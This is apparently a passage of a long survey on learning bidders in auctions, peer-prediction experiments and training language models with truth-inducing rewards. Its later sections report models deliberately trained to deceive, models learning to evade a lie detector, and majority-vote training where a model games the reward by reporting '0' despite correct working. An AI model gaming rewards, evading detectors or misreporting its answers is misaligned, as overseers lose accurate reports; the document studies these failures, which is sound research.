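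These bidders had no memory of previous auctions beyond their estimates, so they couldn't have learned to punish a rival for bidding more. Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute the low bids to outdated estimates. Suppose both bidders bid 0.30 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. One of them discovers that bidding 0.35 wins every time and earns 0.65. The other starts losing and tries other bids until it also reaches 0.35. Each now earns only 0.325, but their estimates for 0.30 still date from when that bid earned 0.35, so both are drawn back to it.

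In a second-price auction, the bidder that moves up has no reason to stop at 0.35, because it pays the same price with any winning bid. The next time the two bidders make the same bid, that bid therefore tends to be higher.

Banchio and Skrzypacz also tested other explanations, including that honesty is a dominant strategy only in the second-price auction. They simulated auctions in which the winner pays a mixture of its own bid and the second-highest. These have no dominant strategy, but bids still reached 0.95 when the price was close enough to the second-highest bid. Another explanation was that a first-price bidder has fewer profitable bids to discover, but the pattern remained when bidders could experiment only with neighbouring bids. When bidders started from low bids and explored enough, bids returned to high levels in the second-price auction but not in the first-price auction. Adding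 an artificial push towards lower bids produced low bids in the second-price auction as well, which supports their own explanation.

First-price bids rose to about 0.90 when bidders learned, after each auction, the lowest bid that would have won. With this information, bidders can update their estimates for every bid, not just the one they made. A bidder at 0.35 learns that 0.30 would have lost, so its estimates no longer favor returning to 0.30. Google began to provide this information when it switched its display-ad auctions to the first-price format in 2019. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that more sophisticated bidders might use the same information to monitor each other and collude.

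### Why the auction ranking reverses

These results seem to contradict the ones for multiplicative weights, but the two studies differ in both the learning algorithm and the bidders' values. In the auctions that Kolumbus and Nisan studied, the second-price format brought in about 0.27 and the first-price format about 0.5. Their bidders had values of 1 and 0.5, while Banchio and Skrzypacz's both had a value of 1.

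The difference in second-price auctions comes largely from the bidders' values. With values of 1 and 0.5, the low-value bidder soon loses the auction no matter what it bids. This doesn't happen to either bidder when their values are equal and the highest allowed bid is 0.95. A bid of 0.95 then earns strictly more than a bid of 0.05 against every possible rival bid. Once both bidders have stopped bidding 0.05, a bid of 0.95 earns strictly more than a bid of 0.10 against every remaining rival bid, and so on up the grid.

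*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves a theorem about this kind of step-by-step elimination. The theorem applies to learners that almost never choose an action if another action would have earned more in nearly every past round. When all players learn this way, they almost always stop using the actions that the elimination removes. The class includes multiplicative weights and all mean-based learners, so these learners would also end up bidding 0.95 in Banchio and Skrzypacz's second-price auction.

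The learning algorithm matters more in first-price auctions than in second-price auctions. Nisan and Zerah's theorem doesn't apply to first-price auctions, because any two losing bids earn the same, so no bid is strictly worse than another against every rival bid. But Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2023), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, cite a separate theorem that mean-based learners reach the equilibrium if at least two bidders share the highest value. With equal values, multiplicative-weights bidders should therefore bid high in both formats, while Q-learners bid high only in the second-price auction. Banchio and Skrzypacz leave open how Q-learners behave with unequal values.

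Nisan and Zerah also simulated a pricing game between two sellers, in which multiplicative weights led to competitive prices and Q-learning to much higher ones. They attribute the difference to the weight that Q-learning puts on future profit. Their Q-learners remember the last prices, so they can learn to avoid price cuts, which lead to a period of low profits. Memory alone isn't enough to produce the higher prices, because multiplicative weights stays in the protected class even if it runs a separate copy for each recent history.

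### Neural bidders in self-play

Simulations with neural networks have mostly reached equilibrium in auctions. In self-play, each bidder is a network that turns a value into a bid, and all the networks train against one another. Ordinary gradients work badly here because a small change in a bid usually has no effect on who wins but sometimes changes the winner abruptly. Neural Pseudogradient Ascent, a method by Bichler and co-authors, instead estimates how payoffs change with the network's parameters. *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* (2021) reports that the method converged to approximate equilibria in standard auctions for single items and for bundles. The paper also proves a sufficient condition for almost certain convergence.

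*Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) reports that the method also found equilibria in auctions with unequal bidders and in markets with infinitely many equilibria, and that earlier methods of this kind could handle only single-stage games.

These auctions favour honesty because values vary, as they do in Feng and colleagues' auction theorem. Each network also maximizes its profit from a single auction, so it gains nothing by giving up profit now to keep prices low later.

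Bichler and colleagues found similar results with Exp3, a version of multiplicative weights for bidders that see only the profit from the bid they made. Exp3 is closer to the learners in real ad auctions. In simulations with three bidders and values redrawn every round, it learned to bid close to the equilibrium over ten million rounds. It also reached the equilibrium in Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auction with fixed values, so limited feedback alone doesn't cause the low bids in that auction.

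Low revenue can also occur in equilibrium. Many advertising agents maximize return on investment, the ratio of profit to cost, instead of profit. With two bidders, values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a reserve price of 0.05, a bidder with value 1 should bid about 0.50 in a first-price auction if it maximizes profit, but 0.25 if it maximizes return on investment. Bichler and colleagues prove that bidding one's true value remains a best response in a second-price auction under either objective.

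Neural networks can learn to keep prices high when their objective includes future profit. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied neural-network sellers that maximize their long-run average profit in a repeated pricing game. They could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods. In 36% of simulations, they had learned punishments that made it unprofitable to depart from the high price for one period. In the rest, the profitable departures typically gained only hundredths of a percent, so a learner would benefit little from finding them.

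### Starting estimates and exploration

Banchio and Skrzypacz started their bidders with an estimate of 100 for every bid, more than any bid could earn, so that the bidders would try every option. Bichler and colleagues replicated the low bids in first-price auctions with these settings. But when the estimates started at zero and the bidders kept exploring at a constant rate, the bids reached the equilibrium. Revenue also rose when the two bidders used different settings, or when the weight on future profit was 0.25 instead of 0.99.

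The update formula suggests why this weight matters. Suppose a bidder's estimates have settled at the long-run values of sharing the item at bids of 0.30 and 0.35. With a weight of 0.99, those estimates are 35 for 0.30 and 32.5 for 0.35. If the bidder returns to 0.30 while its rival stays at 0.35, it must lose about 150 rounds in a row before its estimate for 0.30 falls below its estimate for 0.35, so the rival has plenty of time to lower its bid too. With a weight of 0.25, this takes only about two losing rounds.

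Bichler and colleagues found that most of the combinations of different algorithms they tested also reached the equilibrium, and they conclude that collusion is the exception. This result weakens the case that ad auctions with many different bidding tools would end up at low prices, but it is less reassuring if most advertisers use the same platform's tool.

The amount of exploration also varies widely between studies. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's main simulations, the chance of a random bid starts at 2.5% and shrinks quickly, so each bidder makes only about 125 such bids in a million auctions. First-price bids also stayed low in their run of 100 million auctions with a constant 0.1% chance, but the bidders kept moving between several low bids instead of settling on one.

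In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, Rawat (2023) varied ten settings at once, including exploration, starting estimates and the number of bidders. Some of the Q-learners made about 45,000 random bids in 100,000 auctions. In the version revised in March 2026, average revenue was 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price auctions, which was not a statistically significant difference. Going from two bidders to four raised revenue by about 21% of the average, far more than the choice of format did.

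Rawat's estimates partly support Banchio and Skrzypacz's findings on feedback. The second-price auction earned about 0.03 more than the first-price auction when bidders updated only the bid they had made, and the first-price auction earned about 0.045 more when they updated every bid. But updating every bid lowered revenue in both formats, by about 0.035 in first-price auctions, whereas Banchio and Skrzypacz found a large increase. That increase may therefore depend on their other settings.

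Rawat also simulated bidders that adjust their bids to spread a fixed budget over many auctions, which he describes as the dominant approach on major advertising platforms. First-price auctions earned more than second-price ones with these bidders, but less with learners that also take information about each auction into account. An auctioneer would therefore need to know which kind of software its bidders use before relying on either result.

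## Evidence from real auctions and paid human participants

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the bidders' values. Real advertisers keep theirs private, so a researcher who studies an ad auction sees the bids but can't directly check whether they are honest. Economists usually assume that the bidders are in equilibrium, then calculate which value would make each bid a best response. That assumption is doubtful for bidders that are still learning.

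### Working back from bids to values

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that bidders have low regret. For any fixed bid *b′* that an advertiser could have used throughout, the search engine can estimate how many extra clicks it would have won, *ΔP*, and how much more it would have cost, *ΔC*. If each click is worth *v* to the advertiser, its regret is at most *ε* when

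*v · ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε* for every *b′*.

Suppose an advertiser got 100 clicks for $50. A higher fixed bid would have won 120 clicks for $70, and a lower one 80 clicks for $34. If the advertiser has no regret, it must value a click at no more than $1, or it would have done better paying $20 more for 20 extra clicks. It must also value a click at $0.80 or more, or it would have done better giving up 20 clicks to save $16. Now suppose the higher bid would have cost only $62. Then no value per click is consistent with zero regret. The best fit is $0.70. At that value, the advertiser made a profit of $20 and would have made $22 with either alternative, so its regret is $2, or about 9% of the best alternative's profit.

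Nekipelov and colleagues applied this method to nine advertiser accounts on Microsoft's search engine Bing over one week. They chose accounts whose bids changed often, up to several times an hour, because these probably used bidding software. Each account contained many listings, which are individual ads with their own bids. For almost 30% of the listings in an account, the smallest regret that could explain the bids was practically zero. For the rest, it was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40%. They suggest that these listings were still learning, but the same pattern could appear if the advertiser's value changed during the week.

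The average bid was about 60% of the inferred value. Bing used a generalized second-price auction, in which bidders can gain by bidding below their values, so this gap isn't evidence against truthful auctions. The true gap may also be smaller, because the method used to infer values can overstate them. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017), which uses the same approach on other auction data, notes that choosing the value with the smallest relative error favours larger values. It also analyses only bidders who stayed for an extended period, although many left quickly. If bidders left because they were frustrated, those who stayed will look like better learners than the group as a whole.

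The method is least informative about bidders who always lose. If a bidder in a second-price auction bids 0.1 while its rival always bids 0.8, it has no regret at any value up to 0.8. The method therefore can't distinguish an honest bidder from one that underbids like the low bidder in Kolumbus and Nisan's auctions. Competition in real ad auctions varies, which narrows the range of possible values, but the estimate still depends on how often the bidder comes close to winning.

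### Predicting the next bid

A researcher can test a model of bidding without knowing bidders' true values by checking how well it predicts future bids. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020) did this in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* for thousands of Bing advertisers who bid on popular keywords over two weeks. They fitted each model to the first 90% of an advertiser's active hours and predicted the bids in the remaining 10%.

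The traditional model assumes that an advertiser plays a best response to the previous hour's competition. The main learning model, online gradient descent, moves the bid a small step in the direction that would have raised profit. Noti and Syrgkanis also tested "follow the leader", which picks the best bid against the whole history, and a random forest, a machine-learning method that sees only past bids. In a harder second test, they fitted the models to night-time bids and predicted daytime bids, for 260 advertisers who bid more during the day. The average errors, as a percentage of the actual bid, were:

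| Model | Last 10% of hours | Daytime bids from night-time bids |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the last hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |
| Follow the leader | 23.8% | 16.8% |
| Online gradient descent | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Random forest | 10.4% | 20.3% |

The predictions in the two columns cover different numbers of hours, so the columns aren't comparable. Within each column, gradient descent beats best response, and it also beats the random forest when conditions change.

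This is evidence against constant best responses, but weaker evidence that advertisers minimize regret. Most of the improvement in the first test came from penalizing large changes in the bid. Noti and Syrgkanis fitted the gradient descent step size to each advertiser, so the model could predict little change for an advertiser that rarely changed its bid. The best-response model had no such setting. The learning model may therefore predict bids better partly because advertisers adjust slowly.

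Predictions also improved when the model assumed that advertisers aim for a certain share of the available clicks as well as for profit. The average error in the first test fell from 12.0% to 10.8%, and predictions improved for 68% of advertisers. If advertisers pay partly to be seen, a value per click doesn't fully describe what they want, and an estimate based on clicks alone may overstate how much they value each click.

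The Bing advertisers set their own bids per click. According to *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets*, many display-ad platforms, including Facebook, bid on advertisers' behalf based only on their budgets, so the Bing results may not carry over to those platforms.

### People with known values

Experimenters can assign bidders' values themselves. Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, analysed 24 groups of five people who competed for five ad positions in one auction per second for 25 minutes. The top position had a 38% chance of a click and the bottom one 2%. The players' values per click were 21, 27, 33, 39 and 45 coins. Half the groups used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, in which bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy, and half used the generalized second-price auction. Players in some groups knew their values, while those in other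 groups had to work them out from their earnings.

Players didn't settle on honest bids even when the auction was truthful and they knew their values. In every version they kept changing their bids, and more often as the game went on. Their regret fell over time, but unevenly. In the second half of the game, players with the highest value earned within 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while players with the lowest value earned less than half of what it would have earned them.

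The low-value players bid too much. If everyone bids honestly in the truthful auction, the player with value 21 gets the bottom position for free and earns 0.42 coins per auction. By bidding 30, this player would move up one position and pay 2.43 coins for clicks worth 2.31. Nisan and Noti suggest that these players kept trying to win because playing well meant losing, which was frustrating. The percentages exaggerate the difference because low-value players had little to earn, but Nisan and Noti report that these players' regret was also higher in coins.

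Multiplicative weights errs in the opposite direction in a second-price auction with fixed values, where the low bidder bids too little and the seller loses revenue. In this experiment with human players, revenue matched or exceeded the theoretical prediction, and by the end the allocation of positions achieved about 90–95% of the highest possible total value. An auction that performs well with human bidders may therefore earn much less when algorithms bid.

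Nisan and Noti also used the known values to test the regret-based method. In the truthful auction, its typical error was 23%, the same as the error from averaging each player's bids. In the generalized second-price auction, it was 26%, compared with 29% for a method that assumes best responses and 31% for one that assumes a particular equilibrium. Only the difference from the equilibrium method was statistically significant. All three methods overestimated the values of weak bidders in this auction, and the regret-based estimate of the lowest value averaged 137% of the true value. If weak advertisers on Bing also bid for positions they can't profit from, their inferred values will be too high.

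### Paying people to agree

In a peer-prediction experiment, the researcher can detect lies directly by controlling what each participant observes. In *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014), almost 2,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, played a game about Halloween candy. In each round, the players visit one of two kinds of house, with equal probability. One kind gives M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both give gummy bears otherwise. Each player privately sees one candy and tells a clown which type it was. Players were told that they could claim either type.

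In the four peer-prediction versions, the same three or four people played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't communicate, but they saw the payment table and a summary of the others' past claims. In the fifth version, each worker played alone for a fixed payment. Everyone received $1 plus their average payment from the game.

| Payment rule | Honest play pays | Identical claims pay | What happened |
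|---|---|---|---|
| Matches pay, most for M&M's | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | About 46% of games ended with everyone claiming M&M's, and about 5% ended honest |
| All matches pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% of games ended with everyone claiming gummy bears, and under 4% ended honest |
| Unanimity isn't an equilibrium | $0.91 | $0.80 | No game ended honest, and over half of players used a nearly random strategy |
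| Unanimity pays little | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game ended honest, and 26% of players were always claiming M&M's by the end |
| Fixed payment, playing alone | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two thirds of players were honest throughout |

Gao and colleagues inferred the players' strategies with a statistical model that assumes each player follows one of four strategies and occasionally switches. They got almost the same results from a simpler check, in which they looked for players whose claims fitted one strategy until the end.

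Under the second rule, output agreement, honesty spreads against "always gummy bears" in the replicator dynamics only if at least 85% of the population is honest. About a third of the players started out honest, so the model also predicts a move away from honesty. But the players didn't have to rely on trial and error. In the exit survey, some said they chose gummy bears because other players were more likely to receive them. A multiplicative-weights learner with a small learning rate would barely have changed its behaviour in 20 rounds.

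The third and fourth rules kept players away from unanimous claims without making them honest. The fourth may have failed partly because players were already earning $0.57 on average, more than they would have if everyone had been honest.

Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes about as much effort as lying. A later survey, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), gives the same interpretation of the results. However, the players who received a fixed payment also played alone and never saw anyone else's claims, so the payments may not explain the whole difference.

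Their honesty is also weak evidence about learning algorithms. With a fixed payment, every claim earns the same amount, so multiplicative weights would keep whatever mix of strategies it started with. The players must have been honest for another reason, such as a norm against lying or, as Gao and colleagues explain it, because reporting the candy they saw was the easiest thing to do.

### A task with many possible answers

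Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, object that the game Gao and colleagues tested took little effort and that its repeated rounds were unlike normal crowd work. They instead asked Mechanical Turk workers to count the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The correct total was 34. The average answer was off by about 1 without a hint, but by 5.6 when the instructions said that such images contained 60 devices on average.

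A bonus for simple agreement could make this bias worse, because common answers are the easiest to match. Faltings and colleagues mention the ESP game, in which two players score by giving an image the same label. Players could score with very common words, so the game made some of these words "taboo" and gave no points for them.

The *peer truth serum* pays more for matching on an unusual answer. A worker who gives answer *a* and matches a randomly chosen peer receives

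*c / R(a)*,

where *R(a)* is the share of earlier answers equal to *a* and *c* is a constant. Suppose 20% of earlier answers were 60 and 5% were 34. A worker who counts 34 now thinks that a peer has a 15% chance of saying 34 and still a 20% chance of saying 60. Simple agreement favours reporting 60. Under the peer truth serum, reporting 34 earns 3*c* on average and reporting 60 earns only *c*.

Faltings and colleagues report that the serum corrected the bias and raised accuracy by up to 80%. Workers probably didn't coordinate widely on an arbitrary number, since that would have made their answers less accurate. Coordination was difficult because they could choose from dozens of plausible numbers and, with only one photograph, had no repeated rounds in which to learn what others would say. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the serum would perform with participants who have time to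 learn.

The serum still has an uninformative equilibrium in which everyone reports one of the least common answers. Faltings and colleagues propose calculating *R* from a group of similar tasks and keeping it secret, so that workers don't know which answer to coordinate on. Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca developed a later version in *Incentives for effort in crowdsourcing using the peer truth serum* (2016) and reported that an experiment supported its theoretical properties.

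People have also responded well to a truth-inducing payment in a survey. In a 2012 study cited by Gao and colleagues, John, Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed psychologists anonymously about questionable research practices. Respondents admitted to more of them when the researchers used the Bayesian truth serum, a related method that also asks people to predict others' answers. As with the photograph, people answering a survey have little chance to learn which answers pay best.

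## Experiments that train language models on truth-inducing rewards

Unlike a survey respondent who answers once, a language model in training answers thousands of questions, and each update shifts it towards the answers that earned the most reward. This gives an uninformative habit plenty of time to become dominant. Whether it does depends heavily on the training method. One experiment used a reward taken directly from the peer-prediction literature to rank a fixed set of answers, while others rewarded a model over many training steps for agreeing with itself.

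### A small model keeps score

Qiu and colleagues reward an answer for helping an expert model predict another participant's answer. In their illustration, Eve, Ruth and Grace answer a question about the best evidence rule, a legal rule on proving what a document contains. Eve makes up something about a mind-reading specialist. The expert model gives another participant's answer a log-probability of −309.0 before seeing Eve's answer and −325.4 after, so Eve earns −16.4 on that comparison. Over all comparisons, Eve scores −16.7, Ruth 34.9 and Grace 33.8.

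The expert's prompt contains three earlier questions with both participants' answers, then the new question and the reference answer. A program then reads the probability the expert assigns to the other participant's exact text, and the expert never judges whether an answer is right.

The equilibrium theorem behind the score is easy to check on the two graders used earlier, whose impressions match 80% of the time. If both are honest and the expert knows how their impressions are related, each earns on average

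*0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19*.

This is the mutual information between the two impressions, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Rewriting an answer can't raise it, so no equilibrium earns more than the honest one. A constant report earns 0. A grader that flips its reports while its peer stays honest earns −0.64, because the expert treats the reports as honest. But if both graders flip and the expert expects it, they earn 0.19 again, so honesty ties for the best equilibrium, as it does under correlated agreement.

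Qiu and colleagues call the theorem's assumption of shared prior beliefs unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using the method. Their training experiment violates this assumption, since the expert has 135 million parameters and the participants have eight billion.

### Undoing deceptive training

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then tried to repair it with peer prediction. Before the fine-tuning, the model answered 50.80% of the test questions correctly. The researchers split 37,079 questions in 85 subjects evenly between training and testing, and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

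For the repair, the small expert scored answers from four copies of Llama, one of them under instructions to deceive. Qiu and colleagues trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The paper's chart gives these accuracies, and the recovery figures appear to belong to the peer-prediction runs:

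| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Best accuracy during recovery | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.10% | 47.91% | 62% |
| 5,000 | 37.45% | 44.08% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.24% | 43.23% | 54% |

Qiu and colleagues say that training recovered most of the drop in accuracy, which is slightly generous because the range of recovery starts at 50%. The effect is still sizeable for a scorer about one-sixtieth the size of the model it trains. Accuracy is a reasonable proxy for honesty here because the model could answer about half of the questions before the deceptive training, so much of the recovery probably comes from the model again reporting what it already knew.

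The main control replaced the peer-prediction score with a judge model that rated each answer from 1 to 10. Training on pairs ranked by a judge led to less recovery, whether the judge was the same small size or had seven billion parameters. The ranking therefore matters, but none of the comparison runs used randomly ordered pairs, so it isn't clear how much any further training on mostly ordinary answers would have reversed the effects of the deceptive training.

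The same training had little effect on an undamaged Llama model. So there is evidence that this reward can restore truthfulness, but not that it can make an ordinary model more truthful.

### A result the theorem doesn't explain

Smaller experts did better than larger ones in many of the tests. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert, so wrong answers tended to score higher with the larger expert. When a model acted as a plain judge instead, the correlation rose from −0.02 to 0.24 over the same sizes.

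Qiu and colleagues explain this with a courtroom analogy. A juror who can work out the case alone hardly needs the informant, but a weak juror has to rely on the testimony, so an honest informant helps the weak juror a lot and a dishonest one does a lot of harm. This explanation is plausible, but their theorem doesn't describe this situation, because it assumes that the participants and the expert have the same beliefs.

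Tests with only two participants make the gap clearer. Qiu and colleagues ran two copies of a model, one instructed to be honest and the other to deceive. As noted earlier, the two copies would tie if the expert's probabilities were consistent with each other, but they often didn't. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest copy of Qwen2.5-7B scored higher on 78.5% of questions. The honest copy scored higher on 53.1% when Mistral-7B served as both expert and participants, and on 44.3%, less often than chance, when Qwen2.5-3B scored copies of Qwen2.5-7B.

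The advantage of honesty in the first case must come from inconsistencies in the expert's probabilities, or from a term in the published algorithm that the theorem leaves out, which rewards each answer for how well it predicts itself. Either way, the advantage depends on how small language models react to text, so a developer would have to check that it holds for each new combination of models.

A developer would also have to check each subject separately. Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between average score and average accuracy was about 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suspect that beliefs differ less in scientific subjects, which would bring those subjects closer to the theorem's assumption.

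In other, more encouraging checks, the pattern held when the participants came from different model families. It also held when honest and deceptive participants were equally common, so the score doesn't simply reward resemblance to an honest majority. The same was true for a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, without any instruction to deceive. These checks tested how well the score detects deception, but didn't involve training a model on the score.

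### What fixed pairs can show

DPO minimizes the average of

*−log σ( β · log[π(A⁺)/π₀(A⁺)] − β · log[π(A⁻)/π₀(A⁻)] )*,

where *A⁺* is the preferred answer, *A⁻* the rejected one, *π* the model in training and *π₀* the model before training. *σ* is an S-shaped function, and *β* controls how far the model moves. Only *π* changes during training. The answers, their ranking and the reference model all stay the same.

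This means the expert never scores the trained model's answers. The other participants don't adapt to the model, and the expert doesn't learn. The experiment therefore shows that the score ranks honest answers above deceptive ones often enough to be useful, and that a model can learn from the ranking. It doesn't show that models repeatedly playing the peer-prediction game would converge to honesty. It also can't test whether a constant answer would score higher, because the pool doesn't contain one for the model to learn from.

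To test convergence, researchers would have the trained models answer again, score the new answers and repeat. The population would then change during training. This is risky because, with a larger expert, deceptive participants outscored honest ones once they made up half of the group. In a slide presentation of the work, Qiu and colleagues list collusion, and training the expert along with the participants, as directions for future research. They suggest countering collusion with a large and diverse group of participants, but describe such remedies as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

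A reward that works on fixed pairs of answers may fail once the model can search for ways around it. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* provides direct evidence from training in which a lie detector helps decide which answers get rewarded. With DPO, which trains on fixed pairs, the models deceived less than 25% of the time for realistic detectors. With GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples and scores the model's own answers during training, some models learned to evade the detector and deceived more than 85% of the time. GRPO produced honest models if the detector caught enough lies or if a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour.

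### Paying a model to agree with itself

Majority-vote training involves that kind of search. The model answers a question many times, a program treats the most common final answer as correct, and every attempt that gave that answer receives a reward of 1. This is an output-agreement mechanism applied to samples from one network.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. In each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and the researchers then updated it with a policy gradient. They trained on three collections of problems and tested on three separate sets of competition questions.

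At first, this worked about as well as training on the correct answers. Peak accuracy on the test sets was roughly double the original model's for every training collection, and for two of them it matched the accuracy from training on correct answers.

On DAPO, the third and hardest collection, with 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. Training on correct answers kept improving the model slowly past that point. As accuracy fell, the reward that the training was maximizing jumped. The same collapse happened on one of the easier collections after more than two passes through the data. Shafayat and colleagues found that after the collapse, the model wrote essentially random text followed by almost the same final answer for every problem.

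They had included a penalty for moving away from the original model, but its coefficient was only 0.001. By the formula given earlier, a reward gain of 0.1 would multiply the odds of the higher-reward behaviour by exp(100), so the penalty was unlikely to prevent this.

### Why it works at first

When a question has only two likely answers and two samples earn 1 each for agreeing, the average reward depends on the probability *x* that the model gives the right answer. A right answer earns *x* on average and a wrong one earns 1 − *x*, so training favours the right answer only if *x* is above one half. Voting among many samples also tends to favour the answer the model gives most often. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time, the most common wrong answer 30%, and the rest are scattered, the right answer wins a vote among 32 samples about three times in four.

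*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the general result that, for a single question, gradient ascent on the majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong.

This can still raise accuracy a great deal. Suppose the right answer is the model's most likely answer on 60% of the questions, and the model gives it half of the time on those. On the other 40%, a wrong answer is more likely, and the model gives the right one a fifth of the time. Accuracy starts at 38%. Once the model always gives its most likely answer, accuracy is 60%, although the model hasn't learned to solve any question it couldn't already solve. After that, the model can't learn anything more from the reward on these questions.

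The early gains may also be weaker evidence about the effect of voting than they seem. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) surveys work that traced gains from label-free training to contaminated data, or found gains even with spurious rewards. According to the paper, it is still unsettled when such training works.

### Is the collapse an uninformative equilibrium?

It is, by the definition used for the graders. The final answer barely depends on the question, and a single attempt with a different answer would lose the vote and earn nothing. Honest solving can at best tie with this, because the constant answer earns the maximum reward of 1 every time.

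The tie occurs when the model has become unanimous on each question separately, so that it also earns 1 while its answers still depend on the question. Which of the two outcomes training reaches seems to depend on how often the model sees new questions. On a new question, a model that tries to solve it might agree with its own majority in 60% of attempts and earn 0.6, while a model that always answers "0" would earn 1. The constant answer therefore has an advantage as long as new questions keep arriving. If training repeats a small set of questions, the advantage disappears once the model is unanimous on each one. Every attempt then earns the same reward, so training has nothing left to reinforce.

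The experiments fit this account. Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the 30 problems of one competition, AIME 2024, and accuracy levelled off without collapsing. For nearly every problem, the model gave the same answer each time, but its answers differed from problem to problem. Shafayat and colleagues conjecture much the same explanation.

All of the samples came from one set of weights, so they moved to the constant answer together without participants having to coordinate, like the graders with shared weights discussed earlier.

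Whether the model is lying in this state depends on the run. In the run by Shafayat and colleagues, the text before the final answer was random, so the model no longer had an honest answer to misreport. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a clearer case of lying, in which the model worked through a problem with correct steps and then put "0" in the final answer box. In mechanism design terms, it had the right private information and misreported it because the false report earned a higher reward.

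The collapse occurs in more than one model. In *Co-rewarding*, majority-vote training briefly improved accuracy and then drove it almost to zero, while the solutions became short. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares several models and subjects. All the models failed under prolonged training except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which remained stable on mathematics problems with majority voting. Even this model collapsed after about 200 steps when its reward was its own confidence instead.

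### Keeping the peer still

The simplest fix is to collect the votes before training starts. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote on every problem and used the results as fixed labels. Training was much more stable than with votes that changed during training, and accuracy was comparable.

The other grader's answers are stored, so they no longer change along with the model, and the two can't develop a shared habit during training and be rewarded for it. If 3% of the stored answers are "0", a model that always answers "0" earns 0.03, whatever else happens in training. However, mistakes in the stored answers also stay there, and the model is rewarded for repeating them.

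Training only on the easiest third of the DAPO problems also avoided the collapse over three passes through the data, even when the researchers chose the easy problems by how strongly the model agreed with itself, without using correct answers. Tracking accuracy on a small labelled set, for which 1% of the problems was enough, let them stop training before the collapse. But a developer who relies on agreement because nobody can check the answers may have no labelled set.

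| Study | Reward | Training method | Effect on accuracy | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Peer-prediction score | DPO on 120,000 fixed pairs | Recovered 50–62% of the loss from deceptive training | Levelled off by about 3,200 steps and held to 6,400 |
| Shafayat and colleagues, DAPO | Current majority vote | Policy gradient | About doubled at its peak | Fell after 400–600 steps |
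| Shafayat and colleagues, stored votes | Original model's majority vote | Policy gradient | Similar to the current vote | Much more stable |
| Shafayat and colleagues, easy problems | Current majority vote | Policy gradient | Similar to training on correct answers | No collapse in three passes |
| *Co-rewarding*, baseline | Current majority vote | Reinforcement learning | Brief gain | Fell almost to zero |

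The runs that held up either kept the reference answers fixed or used questions on which the model already mostly agreed with itself.

Correlated agreement would remove the reward for answering "0" to every question. But copies of one model could still earn rewards, for example by always answering with the first number in the question, just as graders can by judging essays by length.

### Groups of different models

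Chen and colleagues avoid the problem of shared weights by using a generator and several discriminators built from different base models. The discriminators evaluate the generator's answers, and each earns a score based on how its reports relate to those of its peers. The method is training-free in the sense that online learning changes the discriminators' reporting policies but not the weights of the underlying models.

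With two possible labels, the score depends on the square of

*P(00)P(11) − P(01)P(10)*,

where *P(01)*, for example, is the share of questions on which the first discriminator reports 0 and the second reports 1. For the graders whose impressions match 80% of the time, honest reports give 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. If either one always reports the same label, the expression is zero. More generally, let *z₁* and *z₂* measure how informative each discriminator's reports are, from 1 for honest through 0 for constant to −1 for flipped. The squared score is then

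*0.0225 · z₁² · z₂²*.

Chen and colleagues conclude that honesty is a dominant strategy, which is true in the sense that no other strategy ever earns more, but there are many ties. Flipping the reports earns exactly as much as honesty, and if the peer's reports are constant, every strategy earns zero.

Squaring also weakens the incentive when both discriminators start out nearly uninformative. When both are at 0.1, the reward for becoming slightly more honest is a thousandth of what it is near full honesty, compared with a tenth under correlated agreement. Learners that start far from honesty would therefore get very little signal to learn from.

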